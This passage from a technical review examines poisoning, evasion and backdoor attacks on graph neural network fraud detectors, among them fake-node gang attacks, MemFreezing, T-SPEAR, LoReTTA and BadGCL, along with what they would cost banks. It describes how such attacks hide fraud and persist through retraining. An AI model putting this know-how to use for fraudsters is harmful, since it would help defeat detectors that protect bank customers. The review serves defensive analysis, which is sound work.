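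The large drops are also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues created the anomalies by picking groups of nodes and linking every node in a group to every other. An attack that removes those links removes the anomaly, but the node is still labeled "anomalous", so some of the drop may come from anomalies that no longer exist. This could not happen with stolen money, because a fraudulent transfer stays fraudulent even if the graph around it changes.

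### GNNs that use language models

Some newer GNNs get their node attributes from a language model, which turns text such as a product description into a list of numbers. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (March 2026), Ma, Wang and Yan tested how well 24 such models withstood poisoning, combining eight ways of processing text with three types of GNN. They compared these models with GNNs that used simple text measures such as word counts. The data were three citation networks and a network of Amazon products that customers bought together, and none of the tasks involved fraud.

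In the targeted tests, the researchers changed up to five links for each target and then trained the models on the altered graph. Every target originally had more than ten links. On Cora, five changes per target reduced a plain GCN's accuracy on the targets from about 85% to 58%. A GCN whose attributes came from GPT-3.5 and a smaller language model also started at about 85%, but fell only to 68%.

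The results were less clear under Metattack, with 20% of the links changed. Ma and colleagues report that language models made GNNs more robust in nearly all settings. On the Amazon network, the best GCN that used a language model had 84% accuracy under attack and the plain GCN had 64%, but most of that gap existed before the attack, when the figures were about 86% and 66%. On the Pubmed citation network, a GCN that used the language model LLaMA lost 17% of its accuracy, compared with 14% for the plain GCN.

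Metattack also did much less harm in Ma and colleagues' tests than in Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 study. Ma and colleagues changed 20% of the links in Cora, which lowered a plain GCN's accuracy from about 81% to 75%. Zügner and Günnemann lowered accuracy to about the same level by changing only 5% of the links, and to below 50% by changing 25%. The two studies used different versions of the network and different training settings, and it is unclear which difference mattered most. Predicting the damage to a bank's model from either study's figures would be unwise.

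The damage also depended on the type of GNN. On Pubmed, a plain GraphSAGE lost 6% of its accuracy under Metattack, while the plain GCN and graph attention network lost 14% and 15%. Ma and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE is more robust because it keeps a node's own numbers separate from the average over its neighbours. In the worked example, such a model could still use the fraudster's own value of 0.8 after camouflage had lowered the average to 0.5.

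These experiments do not separate the two effects, because the changed links stayed in place during testing. The text attacks come closer, since Ma and colleagues altered only the training nodes' text. The plain GNNs lost at most 8% of their accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, which rewrote whole sentences. Some of that loss could still have come from altered text in the test nodes' neighbours.

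Altering both text and links sometimes reduced accuracy more than altering links alone. On Pubmed, a GCN that used the language model E5-Large had 84.7% accuracy after Metattack alone and 77.1% when sentences were also rewritten. Fraudsters control some text, including payment references and shop descriptions. A payment reference of a few words gives an attacker less text to alter than a scientific abstract does, but it also gives the language model less useful information.

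### Fraud gangs against fraud detectors

The experiments most relevant to fraud did not involve retraining. Choi and colleagues developed MonTi, an evasion attack in which a gang adds fake nodes to make a GNN misclassify the gang's existing fraud nodes as honest.

Methods such as the one by Wang and colleagues add links one at a time, whereas MonTi generates the attributes and links of all the fake nodes together. It does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. This lets it give some fake nodes many links and others few, depending on what suits the gang. The attacker sees the original graph and some of its labels, and uses a surrogate model to plan the attack.

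Choi and colleagues used three datasets:

- 45,900 Yelp reviews, of which 6,656 were spam
- 16,488 news articles, of which 3,898 were fake, linked when the same people had tweeted them
- 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed company, of which 1,264 were fraudulent

They grouped the fraud nodes into gangs and limited the number of fake nodes to a percentage of the size of the gang and its direct neighbourhood. The limit was 5% for reviews and news and 20% for insurance, with a cap for the largest gangs and a minimum of one fake node. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraud nodes that each detector missed before and after the attack, when the attacker's surrogate was a plain GCN. GAGA is a newer fraud detector that combines neighbours in groups.

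| | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |
| Review spam | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical insurance | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The attack was least effective on the only financial dataset, even though it could add proportionally more fake nodes there. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which are built for fraud detection, missed only two to four percentage points more insurance fraud after the attack, while a plain GCN's miss rate rose from 27.7% to 99.5%. Results for plain GCNs therefore probably overstate the danger to specialised systems.

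Knowing the detector did not always help the attacker. On the Yelp reviews, PC-GNN missed 94.2% of the fraud when the attacker planned with a plain GCN, but only 69.9% when the attacker planned with PC-GNN itself. CARE-GNN showed the same pattern. Both detectors keep some neighbours and discard others, and these all-or-nothing choices may make it hard for the attacker to work out which small changes would help. If so, this protection disappears once the attacker switches to a simpler surrogate.

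Choi and colleagues also found that large gangs did more damage. In the fake-news data, the share of fraud that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for the smallest gangs and from 55.0% to 98.7% for the largest. But the smallest gangs could add only one fake node each, while the limit for large gangs was much higher, so the comparison can't show whether large gangs would do more damage with the same number of fake nodes.

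Even when Choi and colleagues connected the fake nodes at random, CARE-GNN missed 79.6% of the fake news, compared with 48.0% before the attack and 88.8% with planned links. A gang without much expertise could therefore greatly weaken this detector by opening accounts and linking them to its own.

The effect of retraining on these results would depend on the labels. If the operator labelled the gang correctly, the next model could learn to recognise the camouflage, perhaps with more false alarms, as in the worked example. If the fake nodes entered the training data labelled as honest, the next model could become worse at detecting the gang. MonTi's success does not indicate which outcome is more likely or how large either effect would be.

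### Which experiments isolate retraining?

In this section, only Zügner and Günnemann's study reports results for all four combinations of weights and graphs. The table gives one example from each set of experiments. The experiments use different measures, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study and measure | Old weights, original graph | Old weights, changed graph | New weights, original graph | New weights, changed graph |
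|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann: accuracy, Cora-ML | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.52 | Below 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues: accuracy, Citeseer | 0.80 | 0.10 | Not reported | 0.12 |
| Zhu and colleagues: ROC-AUC of GAL, Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.72 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.65 |
| Zhu and colleagues: ROC-AUC of GEM, Cora | 0.72 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.49 |
| Ma and colleagues: accuracy of a plain GCN, Cora | 0.81 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.75 |
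| Choi and colleagues: fraud missed by GAGA, insurance | 15.7% | 27.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The one complete row comes from a citation network, and no row covers payments. A Delft study of anti-money-laundering models, described in the section on protecting the retraining process, is closer in subject. Citation and payment networks differ in several ways that affect how well results from one apply to the other.

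The number of labels probably matters most to how much poisoning changes a retrained model. Zügner and Günnemann trained on labels for 10% of Cora-ML, or 281 papers, so each labelled paper had a large influence on the weights. A bank trains on far more accounts, so a few hundred extra links among millions of legitimate ones should have little effect. But if a fraud method has only a few dozen confirmed cases, camouflage around those accounts could change most of what the model learns about it.

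Papers also tend to cite papers on the same topic, so a GCN learns to predict a paper's topic from its neighbours, and links between topics make those predictions less reliable. Fraudsters already have mostly honest neighbours, so a GNN trained on payments learns from mixed neighbourhoods from the start, and adding more of them may change its weights less. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN resisted attack on the insurance data, which fits this explanation, although that test involved no retraining.

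The attackers in the citation experiments also had more freedom than a fraudster would. No gang could change 5% of a large bank's payments. Adding fake accounts is more realistic, but adding 2.5%, as Wang and colleagues did, would mean 25,000 fake accounts at a bank with a million customers. MonTi's limits depend on the size of the gang, which seems more realistic still.

Finally, the citation experiments trained and tested on the same network, and most of them measured overall accuracy. A bank trains on past months and scores later payments, and it needs to know how much fraud it catches within the number of alerts its staff can review. Metattack could cut accuracy on Cora-ML by a third because it could damage the classification of every topic. A gang would want a small blind spot for its own method and no visible change elsewhere. None of these experiments measured whether changing links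 alone can create such a blind spot that persists in the model's weights.

A bank could use a copy of its stored data to look for such a blind spot by comparing a GNN trained with the attacker's accounts to one trained without them, as suggested earlier. To separate the accounts' effect on training from their effect on scoring, it would score a later month of data with both models, first with simulated attack accounts present and then with them removed.

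## How long the effects of poisoning last as the model keeps updating

False payments in a bank's training data can keep changing fraud scores after the bank discovers them. They can do so through the stored transaction graph, the model's weights and, in a temporal GNN, the memory that the model keeps for each node. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls poisoning persistent if its influence survives updates, retraining or attempts to remove it. By that definition, an attack on a fraud detector can persist through the weights after it has stopped affecting scores through the graph.

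### What removes the effect from each place

| Where the effect persists | What ends it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Stored graph: false payments still link accounts | Expiry or deletion of the payments | Corrected labels, new weights |
| Weights: the model has learned from false examples | Retraining from scratch without them, or with corrected labels | Deleting the accounts, a memory reset |
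| Node memory: an account's summarised history includes false events | A reset, then reprocessing of clean events | Deleting the payments, corrected labels |

Old payments drop out of the graph if the bank builds it from a limited period. *A Multi-Scale Graph Learning Framework with Temporal Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes a fraud detector that divides transactions into windows of equal length and builds a separate graph for each. A false payment adds a link only to its own window's graph, although the model also combines information from successive windows. In a single graph that keeps growing, the link stays until somebody deletes it. Correcting an account's label does not remove its links, so an account that a fraudster camouflaged with small payments to honest customers still has those customers as neighbours.

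Retraining from scratch removes the effect of false examples only if they have been dropped from the training data or relabeled correctly. Fine-tuning starts from the poisoned weights and relies on new data to correct them.

After full retraining, the bank also has to rebuild a temporal GNN's memory by running past events through the new model, because the stored numbers have a different meaning under the new weights. Any false payments still in the records enter the new memory too.

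### A blind spot can renew itself

Take the earlier fraud method with 30 examples labelled "fraud" and 30 labelled "honest", including 20 added by the attacker. Its score is 0.5, below the alert threshold of 0.6. Suppose the gang now commits five more such frauds a month and the model misses them all. Victims report a share $q$ of them before the next retraining, and the bank stores the rest as honest. If it retrains on all its history, the score after $n$ months is

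$$\frac{30 + 5qn}{60 + 5n}$$

The score returns to the threshold after three months if victims report every fraud, and after six months if they report 80%. If they report only half, the score stays at 0.5 however often the bank retrains.

A six-month sliding window would not help in the last case. By the time the attacker's 20 examples expire, the bank has stored 15 new frauds with the right label and 15 with the wrong one, so the score is still 0.5. The model's own mistakes have replaced the original poison. A real GNN might recognise the method from other evidence, such as the accounts' neighbours, and recover sooner.

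### How temporal GNNs process events

Some temporal GNNs process a series of snapshots, as EvolveGCN did on the Elliptic data. Others process each event as it arrives. A common example is the Temporal Graph Network (TGN), which keeps a memory for each node, a list of numbers that summarises the node's past interactions. *FINESSE* (2026) uses TGN and a similar model, DyRep, to detect fraud in simulated transactions between customers and merchants, but does not attack either model.

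Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MemFreezing*, describe how these models process events. For a payment, the steps are as follows:

1. The payment generates a message for each of the two accounts. The message combines both accounts' memories, the payment's attributes and the time since the account's last update.
2. Each account's memory changes in response to its messages.
3. When the model has to make a prediction, it combines the account's memory with its neighbours' memories through message passing.

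A simplified version of the second step is

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-g)\,s_{\text{old}} + g\,m$$

where $s$ is the memory, $m$ is the message and $g$ sets how strongly the memory responds. TGN learns how to set $g$, which can differ from one event to the next.

Suppose $g$ is 0.4, an account's memory has a suspicion value of 0.9, and the model flags accounts with values above 0.6. A harmless payment with a message of 0.1 lowers the memory to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the model misses a fraud committed immediately afterwards. If another suspicious event, with a message of 0.9, occurs between the payment and the fraud, the memory rises to 0.71 and the model flags the account.

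After $k$ further events, the harmless payment's share of the memory is $g(1-g)^k$, which here falls from 40% to about 3% after five events. In this simple version, the share depends on the number of events, not the time elapsed. The effect could fade within minutes for a busy shop but might last for months in a dormant mule account. JODIE, another temporal GNN, also reduces the influence of old memories as time passes.

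Timing matters for training too. Budi and Amagasa, in *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs*, prioritize changes in earlier snapshots. Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025), in *LORETTA*, point out that past changes quickly lose influence as new edges arrive. These views are compatible because an early false event can affect more of the training sequence, while a late one has a stronger effect on the memory the model carries into use. An event after the training cut-off cannot change the weights until the next retraining.

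Investigators would have to trace a suspicious memory back to individual payments to find its source. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* presents a method that attributes shares of a model's output to past events. This could help a bank decide which accounts' memories to reset.

### When deleting false events is not enough

In MemFreezing, an attack by Dai and colleagues, the attacker adds false events whose effects remain in the nodes' memories even after the simulation removes the events. The false events push connected nodes into similar, stable memory states. These nodes then keep sending one another similar messages, so later events change them much less than usual.

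This is evasion, because the model's weights stay fixed. In the main tests, the model predicts future interactions (link prediction) on networks from Wikipedia and Reddit. The attacker can alter 5% of the nodes and knows the model's weights and every node's memory. The table shows TGN's accuracy on Wikipedia, averaged over all predictions since the attack. The fake-node attack is the one by Wang and colleagues from the previous section.

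| | At the attack | 25 time steps later | 50 time steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-node attack | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MemFreezing | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Accuracy without an attack was 0.93, so the effect of the fake-node attack had faded by step 25. The damage from MemFreezing kept growing. If every time step had about the same number of predictions, accuracy under MemFreezing was about 0.70 over the second 25 steps.

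A fraudster would struggle to copy this attack. It targets the most connected nodes, which in a payment network would include large shops, and calculates the exact message that each should receive. Payments allow much less freedom because their attributes have to be amounts, dates and other facts that the bank can check. Still, the result suggests that deleting false payments may not solve the problem. A memory reset should end this attack, because the weights never changed.

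### Three poisoning attacks on temporal GNNs

*Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2023) introduced T-SPEAR, an early poisoning attack on temporal GNNs that process individual events. T-SPEAR uses a surrogate model to find unlikely links and adds them to the data. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the High Impact Attack, which both adds and deletes links, concentrating on nodes that are growing fast or connect different parts of the network. LoReTTA (Pal and colleagues) deletes influential links and replaces each with a false one, without using a surrogate model.

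All three studies tested TGN, JODIE and two models without node memory, TGAT and DySAT. The task was always link prediction, never fraud detection.

| | T-SPEAR | High Impact Attack | LoReTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Added links | Added and deleted links | Deleted links, each replaced by a false one |
| Data changed | Training, validation and test | Training | Training |
| Networks | Wikipedia, online course (MOOC), student messages (UCI), Bitcoin trust ratings | Wikipedia, Reddit, MOOC, LastFM, Bitcoin trust ratings | Wikipedia, MOOC, UCI, Enron emails |
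| Reported average drop with a 30% budget | 18.9% | 35.55% | 29.47% |

The scores are mean reciprocal ranks. The model ranks a node's real partner against randomly chosen alternatives, and each ranking gets 1 point if the real partner comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on. The studies multiply the average by 100.

Poisoning is easier in link prediction in one respect, because the model trains on existing links as examples of what to predict, so every link an attacker adds is also a false training label. In fraud detection, a false payment also adds a link, but the bank decides separately whether to label it as fraud.

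T-SPEAR and LoReTTA each impose four limits to keep their changes plausible. They cap the number of changes, at 30% of the original links in the main tests. False links must follow the usual distribution of times and connect recently active nodes. Finally, T-SPEAR limits the number of false links per node, while LoReTTA tries to keep each node's total number of links the same.

These limits make the changes less noticeable, but a fraudster still cannot delete 30% of a bank's past payments. LoReTTA also seems to exceed its budget, which is supposed to cover deletions and additions together. It deletes as many links as the full budget allows and then adds the same number.

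### How much damage did the attacks cause?

T-SPEAR lowered scores by an average of 18.9%, compared with 14.7% for random links, so most of its effect did not require careful planning. Because Lee and colleagues also put false links in the test data, their results combine damage to the model's weights with damage to the graph and the node memories.

Node memory may make a model more vulnerable to T-SPEAR, but the attack's results do not establish this. Lee and colleagues say memory is why the attack is particularly effective against TGN and JODIE. On MOOC, JODIE lost 39% of its score, but TGN lost only 22%, about the same as the two models without memory. On the Bitcoin ratings, TGAT, which has no memory, lost 22%, while TGN lost only 6%.

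Pal and colleagues reran T-SPEAR with only the training data poisoned, which comes closer to testing what persists after an attack. The table shows their scores for TGN, with the most damaging version of LoReTTA for each network.

| Network | No attack | Random links added | T-SPEAR | LoReTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 54.1 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 15.4 |
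| Enron | 27.9 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 12.3 |

T-SPEAR did no more damage here than random links did. Its advantage in the original study may therefore have come mostly from false links in the later data. If so, clean new events would remove that part of the damage.

The "no attack" column is questionable because Pal and colleagues probably copied some of its scores from Lee and colleagues, whose test set-up does not seem comparable. For the three networks that both studies used, the clean scores are identical, including the variation between runs. Yet random links lowered TGN's MOOC score to 55.4 in the earlier study and to 31.9 in the later one, even though the later study left the test data clean. On Enron, attacks that only deleted links appeared to raise the score from 27.9 to between 41 and 54. Some of the difference between the clean and attacked scores is therefore probably due to the set-up.

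The comparison with random links is safer, and LoReTTA clearly did more damage than random links on all four networks. LoReTTA's headline average is less reliable. It averages one figure per network: 15.6% for Enron, 28.8% for UCI, 31.5% for Wikipedia and 42.0% for MOOC. Three of these match the percentage points that TGN lost, so the average does not cover four models as stated. The Wikipedia figure matches the result of a rival attack that only deletes links, whereas the largest drop LoReTTA itself caused for TGN on Wikipedia was about 26 points.

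LoReTTA also depended heavily on seeing all the training data, at least on UCI, whereas a fraudster sees only a tiny part of a bank's data. With full access, its main versions reduced TGN's score to between 15 and 18. With access to 80% of the data, the score was 34 to 36, which is higher than with random links. Pal and colleagues conclude that more knowledge does not always help an attacker, but in this case it appears to have helped a great deal.

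The High Impact Attack lowered TGN's score from 80.5 to 46.3 on Wikipedia and from 29.3 to 20.1 on the Bitcoin ratings. The 35.55% drop is the average over all networks and models, although the abstract describes it as a maximum. The largest drop was 65%.

Its comparison with T-SPEAR has a more serious problem. Jeon and colleagues report six average scores for JODIE on Reddit, one clean and five under attack, that are identical to those Lee and colleagues reported for JODIE on MOOC. At least some of the comparison figures therefore seem to come from the earlier study, which also poisoned the test data, and this row appears under the wrong network. The claim that the High Impact Attack is much stronger than T-SPEAR needs a new test.

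Lee and colleagues also propose a defence, T-SHIELD, which ignores links that the model scores as unlikely and discourages sudden changes in the numbers that represent a node. It raised TGN's Wikipedia score under T-SPEAR from 60.0 to 76.1. Under LoReTTA, the score was far lower with T-SHIELD than without it, at about 10. Pal and colleagues found that only about 30% of the links its filter removed were false. LoReTTA had replaced 30% of the links, so removing links at random would have worked about as well.

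None of the three studies retrained a model after the attack. They tested models trained once on poisoned data, so their results don't show whether a second or third round of training would repair the model.

### A backdoor that survives later training

In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a GNN during its first task, then trained it on many new tasks in sequence with no further interference.

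The experiments used two citation networks (CoraFull and OGB-Arxiv), a Reddit network and a product network. Each network provided 20 to 35 tasks, and each task introduced two new categories. Of the four continual-learning systems, two relied on replay, one penalised harmful changes to the weights, and one kept separate parameters for different tasks.

The attacker in this experiment poisons a small share of the first task's data, knows the model completely, and controls how it trains on that task, but knows nothing about the later tasks. This is far more power than a fraudster with a few accounts would have, and it fits a dishonest employee or outside supplier better than a customer.

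The table shows results for CoraFull after all 35 tasks, using one of the replay systems. "Backdoor success" is the share of test cases with the attacker's pattern that receive the attacker's chosen label. In the easier setting, the model is given the task each case belongs to and chooses between two labels, while in the harder one it chooses from all 70.

| | Backdoor success, 2 labels | Backdoor success, 70 labels | Ordinary accuracy, 70 labels |
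|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 78.1% |
| Eight ordinary graph backdoors | 50–55% | 3% | 14–19% |
| P-Trojan, designed to survive updates | 89.4% | 67.9% | 58.7% |
| BadGCL | 99.5% | 98.7% | 77.9% |

The ordinary backdoors had almost disappeared. Their 50% success rate is about what an attacker would get if the model guessed between two labels.

The models with ordinary backdoors also forgot most of what they had learned from clean data, so these results don't necessarily show that updates remove backdoors while leaving useful knowledge intact. Average forgetting was between 62% and 68% in the harder setting, compared with 5% without an attack. Poisoning a small share of one task out of 35 should not do that much damage, so the way these attacks were adapted may have disrupted the continual learning. An ordinary backdoor might last longer in a model that remembers its earlier tasks.

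BadGCL survives because its poisoned examples pull the weights in much the same direction as honest ones. Li and colleagues derive a limit on how much the backdoor can fade, which in simplified form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_t) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta_1) + \delta + \Phi + D$$

The left side is the training loss on examples with the attacker's pattern after $t$ tasks, and a low value means the backdoor still works. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta_1)$ is the loss on clean first-task data just after the attack, and $\delta$ is how much that loss is allowed to rise later. $\Phi$ is the initial gap between the backdoor and clean losses. $D$ grows with later changes in the weights. A system that preserves old knowledge keeps $\delta$ and $D$ small, so it also preserves the backdoor if $\Phi$ is small.

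Changing the order of the tasks made little difference. In another test, Li and colleagues replaced a later task with the first one, and the backdoor became stronger again. They call this a benign revisit but also describe the repeated task as poisoned. If it still contained the attacker's examples, the result is unsurprising. A bank could strengthen a backdoor in the same way by keeping mislabelled frauds in a replay store, where they would influence every later update.

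### Does frequent retraining help?

Frequent retraining puts corrected labels to use sooner, but also takes in recent mistakes sooner. Suppose the bank stores a fraud as honest and learns the truth $L$ days later. If it retrains from scratch every $R$ days, an average of $L/R$ retrainings use the wrong label, and each resulting model stays in use for $R$ days. The average time during which the mistake affects the model is

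$$\frac{L}{R} \times R = L$$

If correct labels arrive after 30 days, a wrong label affects the deployed model for 30 days on average, whether the bank retrains weekly or every 90 days. With weekly retraining, each wrong label affects four or five models in a row. With retraining every 90 days, two thirds of wrong labels are corrected before the next model is trained and never affect one, but the rest affect the deployed model for 90 days.

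An attacker who knows the schedule can make the mistake last longer by acting just before a retraining. It then lasts 35 days under the weekly policy and 90 days under the slower one. Frequent retraining therefore limits the worst case, provided that correct labels arrive. The simulation at the Italian bank found similar results for weekly and fortnightly retraining, but it does not test this because no stored theft ever received a correct label.

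More frequent retraining also gives an attacker more chances to add false examples and build on earlier success. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that continued training on clean data may eventually remove backdoors from language models in some settings. However, a bank's retraining data is not clean if it includes undetected fraud.

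Continual learning methods, which prevent forgetting, could preserve a blind spot created by poisoning along with the model's ability to catch older fraud. When Deprez and colleagues fine-tuned a GNN on one laundering pattern after another without such methods, it forgot the earlier patterns almost completely. A blind spot would probably fade just as fast under the same fine-tuning.

The experiments cover only some of the policies that a bank might use:

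| Update policy | Test with an attack | Was the model a GNN? | Were the data financial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining, with less weight on old data | Italian bank simulation | No | Yes |
| One retraining from scratch | Metattack and the fake-node attack | Yes | No |
| Continual learning | BadGCL | Yes | No |
| Fixed weights, updated node memory | MemFreezing | Yes | No |
| Sliding window | None of these studies | – | – |
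| Plain fine-tuning | None of these studies | – | – |

The missing sliding-window test would be especially useful for banks that cannot keep transactions for long. The test would need realistic label delays, because a sliding window drops an attacker's old examples but can fill with new frauds that the model has missed.

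## Where poisoning a fraud or anomaly detector would do the most harm

A month-long blind spot in a fraud detector would probably cost a bank much more in instant transfers than in card payments. Cardholders usually dispute payments they don't recognise, and most of the sums are small. Someone who sends their savings to a fake investment firm by instant transfer can lose thousands of pounds in seconds and may not realise it for a year.

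### Criteria for comparison

Six features of a field largely decide how much damage a poisoned detector could do there:

- Gain: what an attacker earns from each fraud that the weakened model misses, and how often they can repeat it.
- Cost of access: what it costs to add accounts and links to the transaction graph.
- Label delay: how long false examples keep their wrong labels.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can take the money back from the thief. A refund from the bank helps the victim but leaves the thief's profit intact.
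- Automation: whether the model's score blocks or releases a payment directly, or goes to a person first.
- Wrongful flags: what happens to honest people when false positives increase.

Label delay deserves the most weight because it determines whether retraining corrects the model's mistakes or repeats them. The other features matter about as much for ordinary fraud as they do for poisoning.

Official and industry loss figures help mainly with the first criterion. They count all fraud that got through, whatever the reason, rather than only fraud caused by poisoning. A high total can even be a sign that poisoning would be difficult, because each confirmed case gives a card issuer a correct label for its next model. British card issuers recorded 3.78 million cases of card fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body.

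### What a weaker model would cost

Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its GNN catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest transfers. The table compares this model with two poisoned versions, one with lower recall and one with a higher false-positive rate.

| Per day | Before poisoning | Recall falls to 80% | False-positive rate rises to 2% |
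|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 800 | 900 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Honest transfers flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

With lower recall, the bank misses 100 more frauds a day, or 3,000 over a 30-day label delay. The average British victim of a bank-transfer scam lost about £2,320 in 2025, so 3,000 such cases would cost about £7 million. The same number of card frauds would cost about £474,000, at an average of £158 each. Both totals count each missed payment as a separate case, so they overstate the loss if one scam involves several payments.

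With the higher false-positive rate, the bank flags 9,990 more honest transfers a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, the bank needs about 208 more people working eight-hour days. If it hires nobody, its staff can check only 52% of the alerts. If they chose those alerts at random, they would find about 469 of the 900 frauds that the model flagged. The bank would then miss 431 more frauds a day, over four times the increase caused by the drop in recall. Checking the highest scores first would reduce this loss, provided that the poisoning had not also changed how the model ranks transfers.

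The balance between these two kinds of damage depends on how rare fraud is. If only 0.01% of transfers were fraudulent, the same drop in recall would make the detector miss ten more frauds a day, while the higher false-positive rate would still add about 10,000 wrongful flags.

*Tide* (van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026), a paper on generating artificial laundering data, reports that rule-based systems for detecting money laundering often have false-positive rates above 95%. This probably means the share of alerts that are false, since no bank could use a system that flagged 95% of its honest customers. An attacker would not need to add many false alerts to overwhelm staff who already handle so many.

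### Instant transfers and card payments

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. British victims lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the European Central Bank puts payment fraud in 2024 at €4.2 billion, including €2.5 billion in credit transfers and €1.3 billion on cards. Fraud made up only 0.001% of the value sent by credit transfer, but very large business payments probably make it look rarer than it is for ordinary customers.

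The sender's side of such a payment often looks normal, because the real customer makes it on their usual phone. Much of the useful evidence is in the receiving account and its links to other accounts. A GNN can use this evidence, so poisoning that made it classify a type of mule account as legitimate could cost the bank one of its better chances to stop the payment.

Mule accounts are also easy to get. Ahmad and Deodhar describe those in India as "cheap to open and disposable once burned". In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the fraud-software firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn that criminals use invented identities and faked selfies to pass identity checks. Both sell defences against such methods, so they have an interest in stressing the danger.

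Instant transfers leave little time for human review. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to settle them within ten seconds, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. The article also cites assessments by the European Banking Authority (EBA) that put the risk of fraud in instant transfers at up to ten times that of standard ones. British law lets banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, but if a poisoned model doesn't flag the payment, the bank may have no reason to hold it.

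Banks recover little of the money sent in fraudulent transfers. The ECB and EBA (2025) report credit-transfer losses of €2.2 billion for 2024, against €2.5 billion in fraudulent transfers. Customers bore about 85% of those losses, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

In Britain, payment firms have to refund most victims. Between October 2024 and March 2026, they refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rules, according to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The consumer group Which? notes that the scheme doesn't cover transfers within the same bank or international transfers.

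Refunds may also improve banks' training data by giving victims a reason to report the fraud. British customers made around 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and firms closed 82% of them within five business days, so banks can get the correct label soon after a victim complains.

The longer delay is the time victims take to realise what has happened, which UK Finance notes can be years in investment and romance scams. Together, these scams made up 45% of British push-payment losses in 2025. They often begin with small payments that look ordinary, and every retraining treats those payments as legitimate until the victim complains.

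Card fraud costs about as much in total, £594.9 million in Britain in 2025, but consists of many small losses. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158, and banks refund almost all victims. Card payments are vulnerable on two of the criteria, because attackers can buy stolen card numbers cheaply and software approves or declines purchases within moments. But disputes produce a steady supply of correct labels, and a chargeback can sometimes recover the money from a dishonest shop.

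The main exception is probably cross-border fraud. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require an extra identity check such as a one-time code. Stopping fraud on those payments depends more on the model, so a blind spot there would lead to larger losses.

### Money laundering and cryptocurrency

Criminals launder between $0.8 trillion and $2 trillion a year, or 2% to 5% of world output, according to a United Nations estimate that Ahmad and Deodhar cite. Authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of that money. These figures measure the money criminals move, so they are not comparable with the losses above. Laundering does harm by making other crimes profitable, including the bank-transfer scams described in the previous part.

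Labels are a particular weakness of anti-money-laundering detectors. Van den Beukel and colleagues report that anti-money-laundering work in the United States costs $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year and yields fewer than 700 convictions. Banks cannot train a GNN on so few court-proven cases, so they rely mostly on their own investigations. Those investigations usually start from an alert, and the bank often never hears what the authorities concluded. If a poisoned model stops raising alerts about one type of account, the bank also loses its main source of labels that could correct the model.

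The delay may be longer for accounts further along the chain. India's registry of suspected criminals has sent banks details of more than two million "first-layer" mule accounts, which receive money directly from victims. A victim's complaint can identify such an account within days. The next accounts in the chain receive money from other mules, who are unlikely to complain, so poisoning that hid these later accounts could last much longer.

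Human review helps honest customers more than it helps the bank find hidden mules. An investigator usually reviews each laundering alert and can correct a false positive, but rarely sees an account the model did not flag.

Cryptocurrency makes several parts of the attack easier. Anyone can create addresses for free and pay a network fee to link them to other people's. On Bitcoin and similar networks, the attacker can also download the whole transaction history, which no bank customer could do with the bank's records. Many experiments assume the attacker knows the complete graph, and cryptocurrency is one of the few fields where that is fairly realistic, although the labels and the model remain private.

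The FBI counted $9.3 billion in reported cryptocurrency losses for 2024. Nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer on the network itself, although an exchange or the issuer of a digital currency can sometimes freeze the money. Labels come slowly from tracing firms and court cases, and they may suddenly stop being useful, as happened in the Elliptic data when a dark market closed.

A public history also helps defenders. If investigators learn a year later that an address belonged to a gang, any exchange can follow its old payments and relabel the addresses around it. Banks find this harder because each has only its own part of the payment network, and many have to delete old records.

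### Insurance claims, marketplaces and computer networks

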